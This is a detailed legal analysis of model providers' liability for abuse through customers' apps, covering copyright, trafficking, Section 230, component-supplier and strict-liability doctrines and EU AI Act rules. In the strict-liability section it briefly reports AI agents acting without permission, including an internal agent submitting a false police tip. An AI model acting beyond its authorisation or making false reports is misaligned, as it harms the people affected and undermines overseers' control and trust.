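Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways. The first is to show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it. The file-sharing companies in an earlier case, Grokster, did this by promoting their software as a way to copy music and films illegally. The second is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.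 Sony itself benefited from this rule in 1984, when the Court refused to hold it liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because people could lawfully record programmes to watch later.

Cox had done neither, and Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement and failing to prevent it was not enough for liability. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes this as a sharp break. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

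A general-purpose model easily passes the Betamax test because it has many lawful uses. A version specially trained to undress people in photographs would fail a similar test, if courts applied one to that kind of harm. Advertising can also turn an ordinary service into an inducement, so a provider should check what its marketing staff and resellers promise. The lack of a filter can support a case for inducement when there is other evidence, as it did in Grokster, but it is not enough by itself.

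#### Sotomayor's narrower reason

Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability far too much. Under its rule, she wrote, an internet company could knowingly sell a connection to a business whose website hosts only pirated material. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third way to prove a case.

In her view, intent can sometimes be inferred from knowledge. If you hand someone a gun, certain that they will shoot somebody with it, a court can treat you as having intended to help even if you hoped nobody would get hurt. Cox knew less than that, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or a coffee shop's customers might share. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own, and Cox could not tell which of those users had copied anything.

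Many model providers know more than Cox did, because they can use their logs to trace each request to an operator's account and, with a safety identifier, to a single end user. In the earlier fashion-preview example, the provider knows that the operator itself is the wrongdoer. A provider that kept supplying this app would have a poor defense under Sotomayor's approach, but a better one under the majority's if it had neither encouraged the operator nor built anything special for it.

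#### Liability without knowledge

The music companies also argued that Cox was vicariously liable. Under this separate rule in copyright law, a company is liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The appeals court rejected the claim because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' copying, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

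Model providers may be more exposed to secondary liability for copyright infringement than internet companies are. Many charge for each request, so they earn money from each infringing output, and they can refuse individual requests. A copyright owner might also skip that claim and argue that the provider made the copy itself, since its computers produced the output.

### How far Cox reaches beyond copyright

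Cox is a copyright ruling, so its two routes to liability do not automatically apply to a lawsuit over a fake nude, a fraud or a cyberattack. Thomas relied mainly on earlier copyright cases and on their similarity to patent law.

He reasoned in part that when Congress wants to make helpers liable, it usually says so in the statute, and that the Copyright Act does not say so. A company sued under another federal statute that does not mention helpers can make the same argument, and Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to try it.

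The argument is much weaker when Congress has made helpers liable by statute, as it did for terrorism and sex trafficking. It is also weaker for claims under state law, which would include many lawsuits over invasion of privacy or fraud. State courts decide for themselves what aiding and abetting requires, and they may prefer Sotomayor's account. A provider would therefore be unwise to treat Cox as permission to keep serving customers it knows are abusive.

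### When a company "should have known"

The Seventh Circuit's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc.* (2023) shows how much the wording of a statute matters. In 2016 a trafficker advertised G.G., a 13-year-old runaway, on the website Backpage and repeatedly sold her for sex. G.G. and her mother later sued Salesforce, a business software company that had worked for Backpage since 2013. Federal law lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the defendant "knew or should have known" had engaged in trafficking.

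"Should have known" is a standard of negligence, so a company can be liable for something it failed to notice. The family pointed to public warnings and news coverage that Salesforce could have noticed. Law enforcement had publicly identified Backpage as a notorious trafficking site by 2008, five years before the first contract, and 21 state attorneys general called on it to close its adult section in 2010. The newspaper in Salesforce's home city published at least 400 prominent articles about Backpage between 2009 and 2017.

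Salesforce argued that it could be liable only if it had known about G.G. in particular. The court disagreed, because under that rule a company could protect itself by never looking at individual victims, and the largest trafficking operations would be the hardest to connect to their suppliers.

The family still had to show that Salesforce took part in Backpage's business. The court assumed that selling a standard product would not be enough, but the family alleged that Salesforce had designed software for Backpage, consulted it at least five times about its needs and helped it grow over several years. The court contrasted this with Taamneh, where the platforms' relationship with ISIS was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", and where the statute required actual knowledge. The court allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. Goldman's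 *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* reports that a later attempt by Salesforce to have the case dismissed also failed.

Salesforce won a different Backpage lawsuit, which Goldman describes in *The 7th Circuit's Section 230 Jurisprudence's Impact on FOSTA Cases*. The court accepted that Salesforce had reason to know of a large trafficking problem on the site, but distinguished between knowing that traffickers use a website and knowing that the website is itself a trafficker. Knowing that someone had advertised the plaintiffs for sex also did not establish that Salesforce should have known anyone would force them into it.

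The trafficking statute matters most to model providers that work closely with a customer. Suppose an escort-advertising site uses a model to write its listings. A provider whose engineers adapt the model for the site and regularly review results with the site's managers closely resembles Salesforce, whereas one whose customer signed up online and pays by card is more like the seller of a standard product. The statute covers trafficking and forced labour, so it does not help most victims of fraud or fake nudes.

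### Section 230 and what the model itself makes

Congress reversed the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 is the main reason victims of abusive posts rarely win lawsuits against social networks. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims, so Cox could not use it. In 2018, Congress added an exception for some trafficking claims.

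The protection applies only to information provided by somebody else. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as one of its providers. Because a model creates the picture it outputs, that picture is hard to describe as entirely the user's, unlike a photo that a user uploads to a social network.

Providers can respond that Section 230 protects them because the user chose the subject, wrote the prompt and perhaps supplied a photograph, and because the statute expressly covers software that analyses, digests or reorganises content. This argument is most persuasive when the model does little more than repeat what it received, for example by translating a defamatory letter. A provider should not count on it when a short request produces a realistic nude body, where it is least persuasive because the model supplied the part that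 makes the picture harmful.

An app operator might argue that the output came from the provider, but the operator's own instructions may have helped produce it, as they did in the fashion-preview app. A social network where someone later posts the resulting fake nude has a much simpler defense, so it may be immune even if it spread the image to thousands of people, while the company that made the image is not.

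The Supreme Court has not resolved these questions. It took a case about Section 230 and recommendation algorithms, Gonzalez v. Google, but decided it on the same grounds as Taamneh, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Relying on an uncertain defense has also become more expensive. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) reports that in August the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hear an early appeal by Meta. A company that loses on Section 230 in those states must now wait for the trial court to finish the case before appealing.

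### Whether a company must scan for known abuse images

Apple planned to check photos for known child sexual abuse material with its own system, NeuralHash, but abandoned the plan. Two people using the names Amy and Jessica then filed a proposed class action over abuse images on its iCloud storage service. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported that they accused Apple of failing to "stop or limit the spread" of this material. They argued that Apple could safely have used existing tools such as PhotoDNA, which its competitors use to recognise known images.

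In July 2026, Judge Wise of the federal trial court in northern California dismissed Amy v. Apple under Section 230. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the order at length. Finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires reviewing what users store, and the judge treated the decision whether to do so as part of a publisher's role. Apple's alleged knowledge that people used iCloud to store CSAM did not change the result. Apple also had not broken any duty to report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, because it had not identified any.

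The judge was unhappy with this result. She wrote that companies are free to look for this material but that "there is no law that obligates companies to proactively do so", and called on lawmakers to change that if they wanted a different outcome. Goldman thinks she gave too little weight to encryption. He argues that making Apple scan private files would create a mechanism that governments could exploit to control people. This is a serious objection to scanning private storage, but it is weaker for a provider that already processes an unencrypted image to edit it.

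The decision gives model providers limited protection. It fits a provider that only stores a photo a user has uploaded. But the judge pointed out that nobody had accused Apple of creating harmful content or altering the abuse images on its servers, and a model that edits a photo does alter it. The ruling also comes from a trial court, and Goldman expects the case to go to the Ninth Circuit next.

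Companies have a weaker defense when victims have no working way to report abuse. In an earlier lawsuit over child abuse material on Twitter, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked most of the claims, but not those about defects in the reporting system. Twitter could have repaired its reporting tools without reviewing or removing anything. On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (Mealey's, 2026). A provider should therefore make sure that its complaint form works for non-customers.

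### Whether looking for abuse increases the risk

Whether monitoring backfires on a provider, as Jennifer Arlen warned it can, depends on the type of claim.

| Type of claim or rule | What the provider's knowledge changes | Effect of looking for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Specific knowledge of a wrongdoer can help prove intent | Raises the risk if the provider finds abuse and keeps helping |
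| Contributory copyright infringement | Knowledge alone is not enough after Cox | Adds little risk; Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favor |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | Nothing; control and direct profit matter | Adds little, although better controls may help show an ability to supervise |
| Copyright protection for companies that host files | Knowing of a specific infringing file means the company must remove it promptly to stay protected | Creates work; the law does not require a search |
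| Trafficking statute | "Should have known" is enough | Usually lowers the risk if the provider acts, because ignorance is a weak defense |
| Section 230, where it applies | Nothing | None; a separate clause protects good-faith removal of objectionable material |
| Reporting of CSAM | The duty to report begins when the company finds it | Creates a duty that the company must then meet |

Claims that a model is a defective product follow different rules. Legislatures could also change the law on any of these points, for example by adopting proposals to shield developers from liability.

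Aiding and abetting liability gives a provider the strongest legal reason not to investigate misuse, since a provider that never investigates may never learn enough to be liable. Deliberate ignorance is still risky. In patent law, Ochoa explains, courts treat a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts may reason similarly about other kinds of secondary liability. If a provider ignores 300 flagged requests from one app because it fears what an investigator would find, it will have trouble claiming that it didn't know. Carelessness alone does not meet the patent standard, so a provider that missed a few ambiguous alerts faces much less risk.

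The danger comes mainly from the delay between finding abuse and acting on it. Suppose an investigator confirms on a Monday what the fashion-preview app does, and a sales manager asks by email to wait three months until the contract ends. From then on, the provider makes each picture with specific knowledge of who ordered it and why, and the email is evidence that it did so for money. Sony used similar messages from Cox employees, and Apple's internal texts were central to the case against it. Cox and Apple both won, but on grounds that may not protect a model provider. Before a provider starts looking for abuse, it should decide who can suspend a customer and how quickly they must do it.

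## Liability as the supplier of a component in someone else's product

A victim can also sue a model provider over its own work, without proving that the provider helped a particular wrongdoer. In a negligence claim, the victim argues that the provider caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, the victim argues that the product was defective, and in principle the provider can lose even if it was careful. The two claims overlap when the plaintiff complains about a product's design, because most American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a careful designer would have asked that too.

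Product liability developed to deal with physical injuries and damaged property, so a business that pays a fake invoice written with a model usually can't recover the money through a product liability claim. Courts are also cautious about claims for emotional distress without physical injury, which is a problem for many victims of fake nudes. These victims may do better with a privacy claim or a statute written for their situation. Product liability also covers products and not services, so a provider may argue that answering requests over an API is a service.

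### The rule for component suppliers

A company that makes ball bearings may sell them for skateboards, hospital beds and washing machines. If it had to study every product and warn its users, bearings would cost much more. The companies that design the finished products also already know more about their dangers. American courts therefore protect the supplier of a sound part from most claims about the finished product.

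The usual statement of this rule is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. Under the text reproduced by The Florida Bar, a component supplier is liable in either of two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

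The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), along with an official comment on what counts as substantial participation. Under that comment, a supplier participates substantially if it helps redesign the finished product around its part, but not if it only builds the part to the customer's specification or gives technical advice about it. In a Texas case that reached the Fifth Circuit, the trial court ruled that Fuji owed no duty to people allegedly killed by a dangerous generator, since Fuji had made only the engine.

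A model provider can plan for the rule on participation fairly easily. If it offers every customer the same model and the same instructions for connecting to it, it does not substantially participate in designing their apps. That changes if its engineers retrain the model for a companion app aimed at teenagers and help write the characters' personalities. Large customers often want this kind of help, so the provider's safety staff should review the finished app whenever its engineers have helped this way.

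Whether a model is itself defective is much less clear. Suppose a model will turn a photograph of anyone into a nude image. A victim would call the missing filter a design defect, since competing models refuse the same request. The provider would answer that it sells a general image editor and that each operator can add the filters its own product needs. This is a good answer when the danger depends on the app, as it does with a model that writes convincing invoices, but a weak one for nudification, because the provider can prevent that harm at the lowest cost.

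### Relying on the customer to warn people

A supplier may also argue that it could trust its customer to pass on a warning, which is known as the sophisticated intermediary defense. The California Supreme Court set out its version in Webb v. Special Electric (2016), which involved a supplier of raw asbestos to a pipe manufacturer. The supplier must have warned its customer, or sold to a customer that already knew about the danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would handle the finished product. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned those people itself.

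Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* quotes the wording of California's component rule, which comes from the same judgment. The rule does not protect the supplier of a material that is itself defective.

The intermediary defense could help a provider whose model sometimes gives wrong drug doses. If the provider explains the problem to a medical software company with its own clinical staff, it can reasonably expect the company to warn doctors. It has much less reason to expect this of an operator it knows only by a payment card number. The defense is almost useless for deliberate abuse, whoever the customer is, because it applies only to claims about a failure to warn, and a warning would not have protected a woman whose colleague uploaded her photo.

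### Foreseeable misuse

People stand on kitchen chairs to reach high shelves. A chair maker should expect this, so it can't defend a flimsy chair by saying that chairs are for sitting on. But a manufacturer doesn't have to guard against misuse that nobody could reasonably anticipate, such as using the chair as a car jack.

A plaintiff has a harder case when the harm results from a deliberate crime, because courts often treat the crime as a new cause that relieves the supplier of responsibility. But they generally do not when the risk of that crime is what made the supplier's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a client's keys in the front door shares responsibility for a burglary that follows. Nudification apps have been common for years, so a provider that launches an image editor today will struggle to argue that this abuse was unforeseeable. The victim still has to show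 that a reasonable precaution was available and would have prevented the harm, which may be difficult if the abuser could have switched to a free model.

Providers have made foreseeability easier to prove by warning the public about their own technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves, and they expect those companies' lawyers to push for less candor. They also give the counterargument that frequent warnings and real efforts to reduce harm show a company is taking care. A provider benefits from that argument only if it acted on its warnings. A memo predicting sexual misuse helps the defense if it led the provider to add a filter, but could support punitive damages if the provider launched without one.

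### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google did not run the app, so the claims against it tested how far liability could extend up the supply chain.

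The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety policies, and the two men left in 2021 to start the company. Google began supplying it with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders.

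The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on Google's motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling contains no finding about what Google did.

The court allowed Garcia to argue that Google was a component supplier, and considered three questions:

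- **Whether Google supplied a part.** It was not enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the company had built the app on Google's architecture.
- **Whether Google took part in the integration.** Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. The court thought this considerable involvement supported the claim. It contrasted an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats together with Saturn, which was not enough to count as substantial participation.
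- **Whether the integration caused the harm.** Garcia said that the model's human-like manner made the app defective and led her son to read too much into what it wrote.

The court also let an aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed. It dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Character Technologies had argued that software can't be a defective product, but Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the court refused to dismiss the case on that basis. The companies had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the court was not prepared to decide at that point that the output was speech.

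The ruling's reasoning about cloud services is its least convincing part. Almost every AI app runs on rented chips, and if renting them out alone counted as substantial participation, any large cloud host could be liable for its customers' designs. The ruling makes more sense as a response to the whole relationship, in which Google allegedly supplied the technology and computing power and had earlier employed the founders as researchers. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

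An ordinary API provider would find it harder than Google would to deny that it supplied a component, because its model plainly is one. But it could more easily deny that it helped design the app, unless its engineers had worked closely with the operator.

The case ended before anyone could test the theory at trial. In January 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle. The agreement included the founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). That period ended in April. Other judges may find the ruling on component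 suppliers persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### The Tennessee teenagers and an app said to run on Grok

In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in northern California. The case is closer than Garcia to the usual arrangement between a provider and an app operator. A man who knew the teenagers or their friends allegedly turned real photos of them, some from a school yearbook, into sexual images and videos. The teenagers say, citing law enforcement, that he used an unnamed app that relied on xAI's model. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported that he used neither the Grok chatbot nor X. The teenagers accuse xAI of licensing its technology to app makers, often abroad, so that it could "outsource the liability".

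The complaint quoted in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI* (Loller, 2026) alleges that the app had licensed the technology or "otherwise purchased its access to Grok", and served as a middleman. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents the teenagers, also alleges that xAI's own servers produced the images that such apps' customers requested. If the plaintiffs can prove this, they can argue that xAI could have refused each request.

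All of this comes from the plaintiffs. xAI did not answer either news organisation's request for comment on the lawsuit, although it had said in January that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. In late November, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) still attributed to the plaintiffs the claim that xAI's tools had turned their childhood photos into abuse material.

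The teenagers are suing under two federal statutes and California law. One, Masha's Law, lets people sue over certain sexual crimes committed against them as children and choose a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their losses. The other is the trafficking statute that G.G. sued Salesforce under.

The plaintiffs may first have difficulty proving that xAI's model produced the images. They have not publicly named the app, and an app can send requests to several models. A contract between the app and xAI would show that the app had access, but only matching request logs or similar technical evidence would tie xAI to particular pictures. The plaintiffs also rely on allegations that xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" for Grok and instructed the model to assume good intent when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". Some of those settings may have applied only to xAI's own chatbot. To show that the component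 itself was defective, the plaintiffs would need to establish what safeguards xAI applied to requests from other companies' apps.

#### The other Grok lawsuits

Several other lawsuits concern images that people made with xAI's own products, so even a win for the plaintiffs would do little to clarify a provider's responsibility for its customers' apps.

Four people are suing xAI in San José in a separate proposed class action. Three say that Grok altered photos they had posted on X and published the results there. The fourth says that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that xAI had asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas. A federal judge in California refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

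On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February. The lawsuits are the first by American states over the issue. They accuse SpaceX of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and promoting the spicy mode without proper safeguards. Stanciuc quotes Virginia's attorney general as calling the companies' assurances false. The cases are less than two weeks old, and the states have not yet proved their claims.

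### Dividing $10 million

When several companies and a user contribute to a harm, a jury may divide the fault among them. Suppose a victim wins $10 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the app operator, 30% to the user and 10% to the model provider. If everyone can pay, the provider ends up paying $1 million.

The provider may pay much more than its share if the operator is insolvent. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the loss when one of them can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from any defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Some states compromise by dividing an insolvent defendant's share among the rest in proportion to their fault. In this example, the operator's $6 million would be split three to one between the user and the provider, bringing what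 they owe to $7.5 million and $2.5 million.

The table assumes that the operator pays nothing and that, under joint and several liability, the user reimburses only its own 30%.

| Rule | Provider's cost if the user can pay | Provider's cost if the user can't pay | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million, or $1 million if the user can't pay |
| Joint and several liability | $7 million | $10 million | $10 million |
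| Insolvent shares divided among the rest | $2.5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Few people who make abuse images have millions of dollars, so the figures for a user who can't pay are usually the realistic ones. A provider with 10% of the fault can then owe either $1 million or $10 million, depending on the liability rule.

States mix these rules. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but generally not for emotional distress. If $2 million of the award covered economic losses and $8 million covered distress, the provider could owe all of the first sum and 10% of the second, or $2.8 million in total. However, California courts have held companies in the supply chain of a single defective product jointly liable for both kinds of loss. A further rule from the American Law Institute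 makes a company that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own, which here would come to $4 million.

When the operator has no money, either the provider or the victim has to bear the loss. Making the provider pay everything can seem unfair if it had only a tenth of the fault, but the victim had none, and the provider chose to do business with the operator and could have checked whether it was insured.

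### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for a supplier

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after the settlement with Garcia. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were only one cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

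The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer in such a sale generally gets the business without its old debts, and people with claims against the company must seek payment from the proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the winning bids as just over $32 million for the app and $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash, and that 42 state attorneys general have objected on privacy grounds. A judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

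The bids total about what the company was losing every six months. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. Bot Mutiny reviewed court papers and found no explanation in them of how the remaining lawsuits would be handled. If the operator in the $10 million example paid its unsecured creditors five cents on the dollar, it would pay $300,000 of its $6 million share.

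Bankruptcy also automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but usually not against its co-defendants. Medmarc, an insurer, notes that dividing liability is especially complex when some parties have gone out of business. If Garcia's case had still been pending in October, Google would have been the obvious defendant to pursue. A model provider should therefore expect that the customers most likely to injure people may also be the least able to pay compensation, particularly young companies that spend most of their money on computing.

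### What an indemnity clause can shift

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. A provider's terms might require each app operator to pay for any claim that arises from its app or its users. If the operator in the example were solvent, the provider might pay the victim $10 million and then recover all of it from the operator, including the $1 million for the provider's own fault. However, many courts enforce an indemnity for the provider's own negligence only if the contract clearly covers it.

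The clause binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the victim can still sue the provider and collect from it. Courts also often refuse to let a company shift the cost of its own deliberate wrongdoing, and no contract can transfer criminal guilt. A provider that knowingly keeps supplying a nudification app can't make the arrangement lawful by having the operator accept all the risk.

An indemnity is also least useful if the operator goes bankrupt, which is when the provider needs it most. The promise then becomes one more unsecured claim. American bankruptcy law also disallows a co-defendant's claim for reimbursement while that claim is contingent, meaning it depends on something that has not happened yet. A provider still fighting the victim's lawsuit may therefore get nothing from the operator's remaining assets.

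Insurance helps because the insurer can pay even if the operator can't. A provider can require riskier operators to carry a policy that also covers the provider. The provider should check the exclusions, since a policy may not cover sexual abuse or deliberate acts. Requiring insurance burdens small, honest operators, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the riskiest apps.

Some providers also indemnify their customers, promising to defend them against copyright claims over a model's output. The promise often applies only if the customer has not switched off safety features or deliberately tried to infringe.

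### The debate over strict liability

Under the rules described so far, a victim usually has to show that the provider was careless or that something was wrong with the model. Strict liability for dangerous activities would remove that requirement. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil compares advanced AI development with blasting or keeping a tiger. People who do these things pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution.

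The idea of holding AI companies strictly liable gained support in autumn 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, mentions that one of Anthropic's internal agents submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that a bipartisan group of senators also pushed to make the makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse, with civil and criminal penalties.

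Supporters think that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. In an article, LawAI, a research group on AI law, points out that after a car crash a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to others. Courts might similarly check whether an AI company used standard safety techniques without asking whether it should have built the system at all.

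Suppose a feature earns a provider $3 million and causes $5 million of harm each year, despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the provider would owe nothing and keep the feature, but under strict liability it would lose $2 million a year, so it would withdraw the feature or look for a safer design. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes strict liability as moving the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit. Providers would also have less reason to avoid writing down warnings, because they would owe compensation whether or not they had foreseen the harm.

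Kahn lists three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first is a serious problem for abuse on other companies' platforms, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to the model provider. If only one victim in five could do so in the example, the provider would expect to pay $1 million a year and would keep the feature. The threat of a lawsuit also can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

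The effect on open-weight models is harder to judge. Their developers often earn little from each user and can't stop misuse after release, so strict liability could prevent many releases. Weil's comparison with a tiger suggests that people who create a danger they can't control should pay for the harm. But many useful models pose no comparable danger, and applying strict liability to all open-weight models would greatly reduce research and competition while adding little safety.

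An AI model provider that had to pay for any harm its customers' apps caused might prefer to run those apps itself, or to supply only large companies with good insurance. Small operators would then lose access to the model even if their products were safe.

Existing law may also be a poor fit, because American courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take care. Everyday uses of a chatbot, such as writing an email, are neither uncommon nor highly dangerous, so Weil's argument depends on treating the development of the most advanced models as a separate, dangerous activity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes Weil as more concerned with harm to outsiders than with how AI companies serve their own customers. The people in abuse images would be among those outsiders.

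Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of extending liability to software and remarks that some supporters are trial lawyers who want more business. That motive is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) supports liability but objects to people who present it as a substitute for regulation. Marcus argues that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. This goes too far, since Garcia got her case past a motion to dismiss under ordinary state law, but lawsuits come only after somebody has been harmed.

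The case for holding a provider strictly liable for misuse through a customer's app, like the case for gatekeeper liability, is much stronger when only a few of the most capable models make the abuse possible, as with a serious cyberattack. In the invoice fraud, strict liability would make the provider pay for harm from letters that looked innocent, when the operator could have caught the fraudsters more easily.

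## Duties that legislation places on each company

Legislation can set a company's duties in advance, while courts decide what a company owed a victim only after the harm, sometimes years later. A regulator can also enforce those duties even if no victim ever learns which model was involved. The European Union has the most detailed rules for model providers. In the United States, the states have written most of the rules, and the White House has asked Congress to stop some of them.

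### What providers must tell their customers in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the AI systems that contain them. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and become part of many products. An AI system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot or a photo editor. A company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is that system's "provider", so most app operators are providers under the Act, even if they rent the model. A business that only uses a finished system, such as a shop that buys a chatbot for its website, is a "deployer".

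Article 53 sets out the basic duties of a company that offers a general-purpose model. The company must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, on request. It must also give app operators enough information, including the acceptable use policy, to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Its other duties concern copyright and a public summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-weight models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is among the most capable. Article 53 doesn't require providers to monitor what their customers do.

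Article 25 divides responsibility for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The chatbot's original provider must give the agency the information and technical access it needs, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will provide.

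These duties do not apply yet. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The rules would do little about fake nudes or false invoices, because photo editors and writing tools are not usually high-risk systems.

### Bans on nudify tools

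The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed those rules, also added a ban that matters much more for image abuse. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

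The amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company may not sell a system in either of two situations:

1. Making this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly make this material with the system, without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

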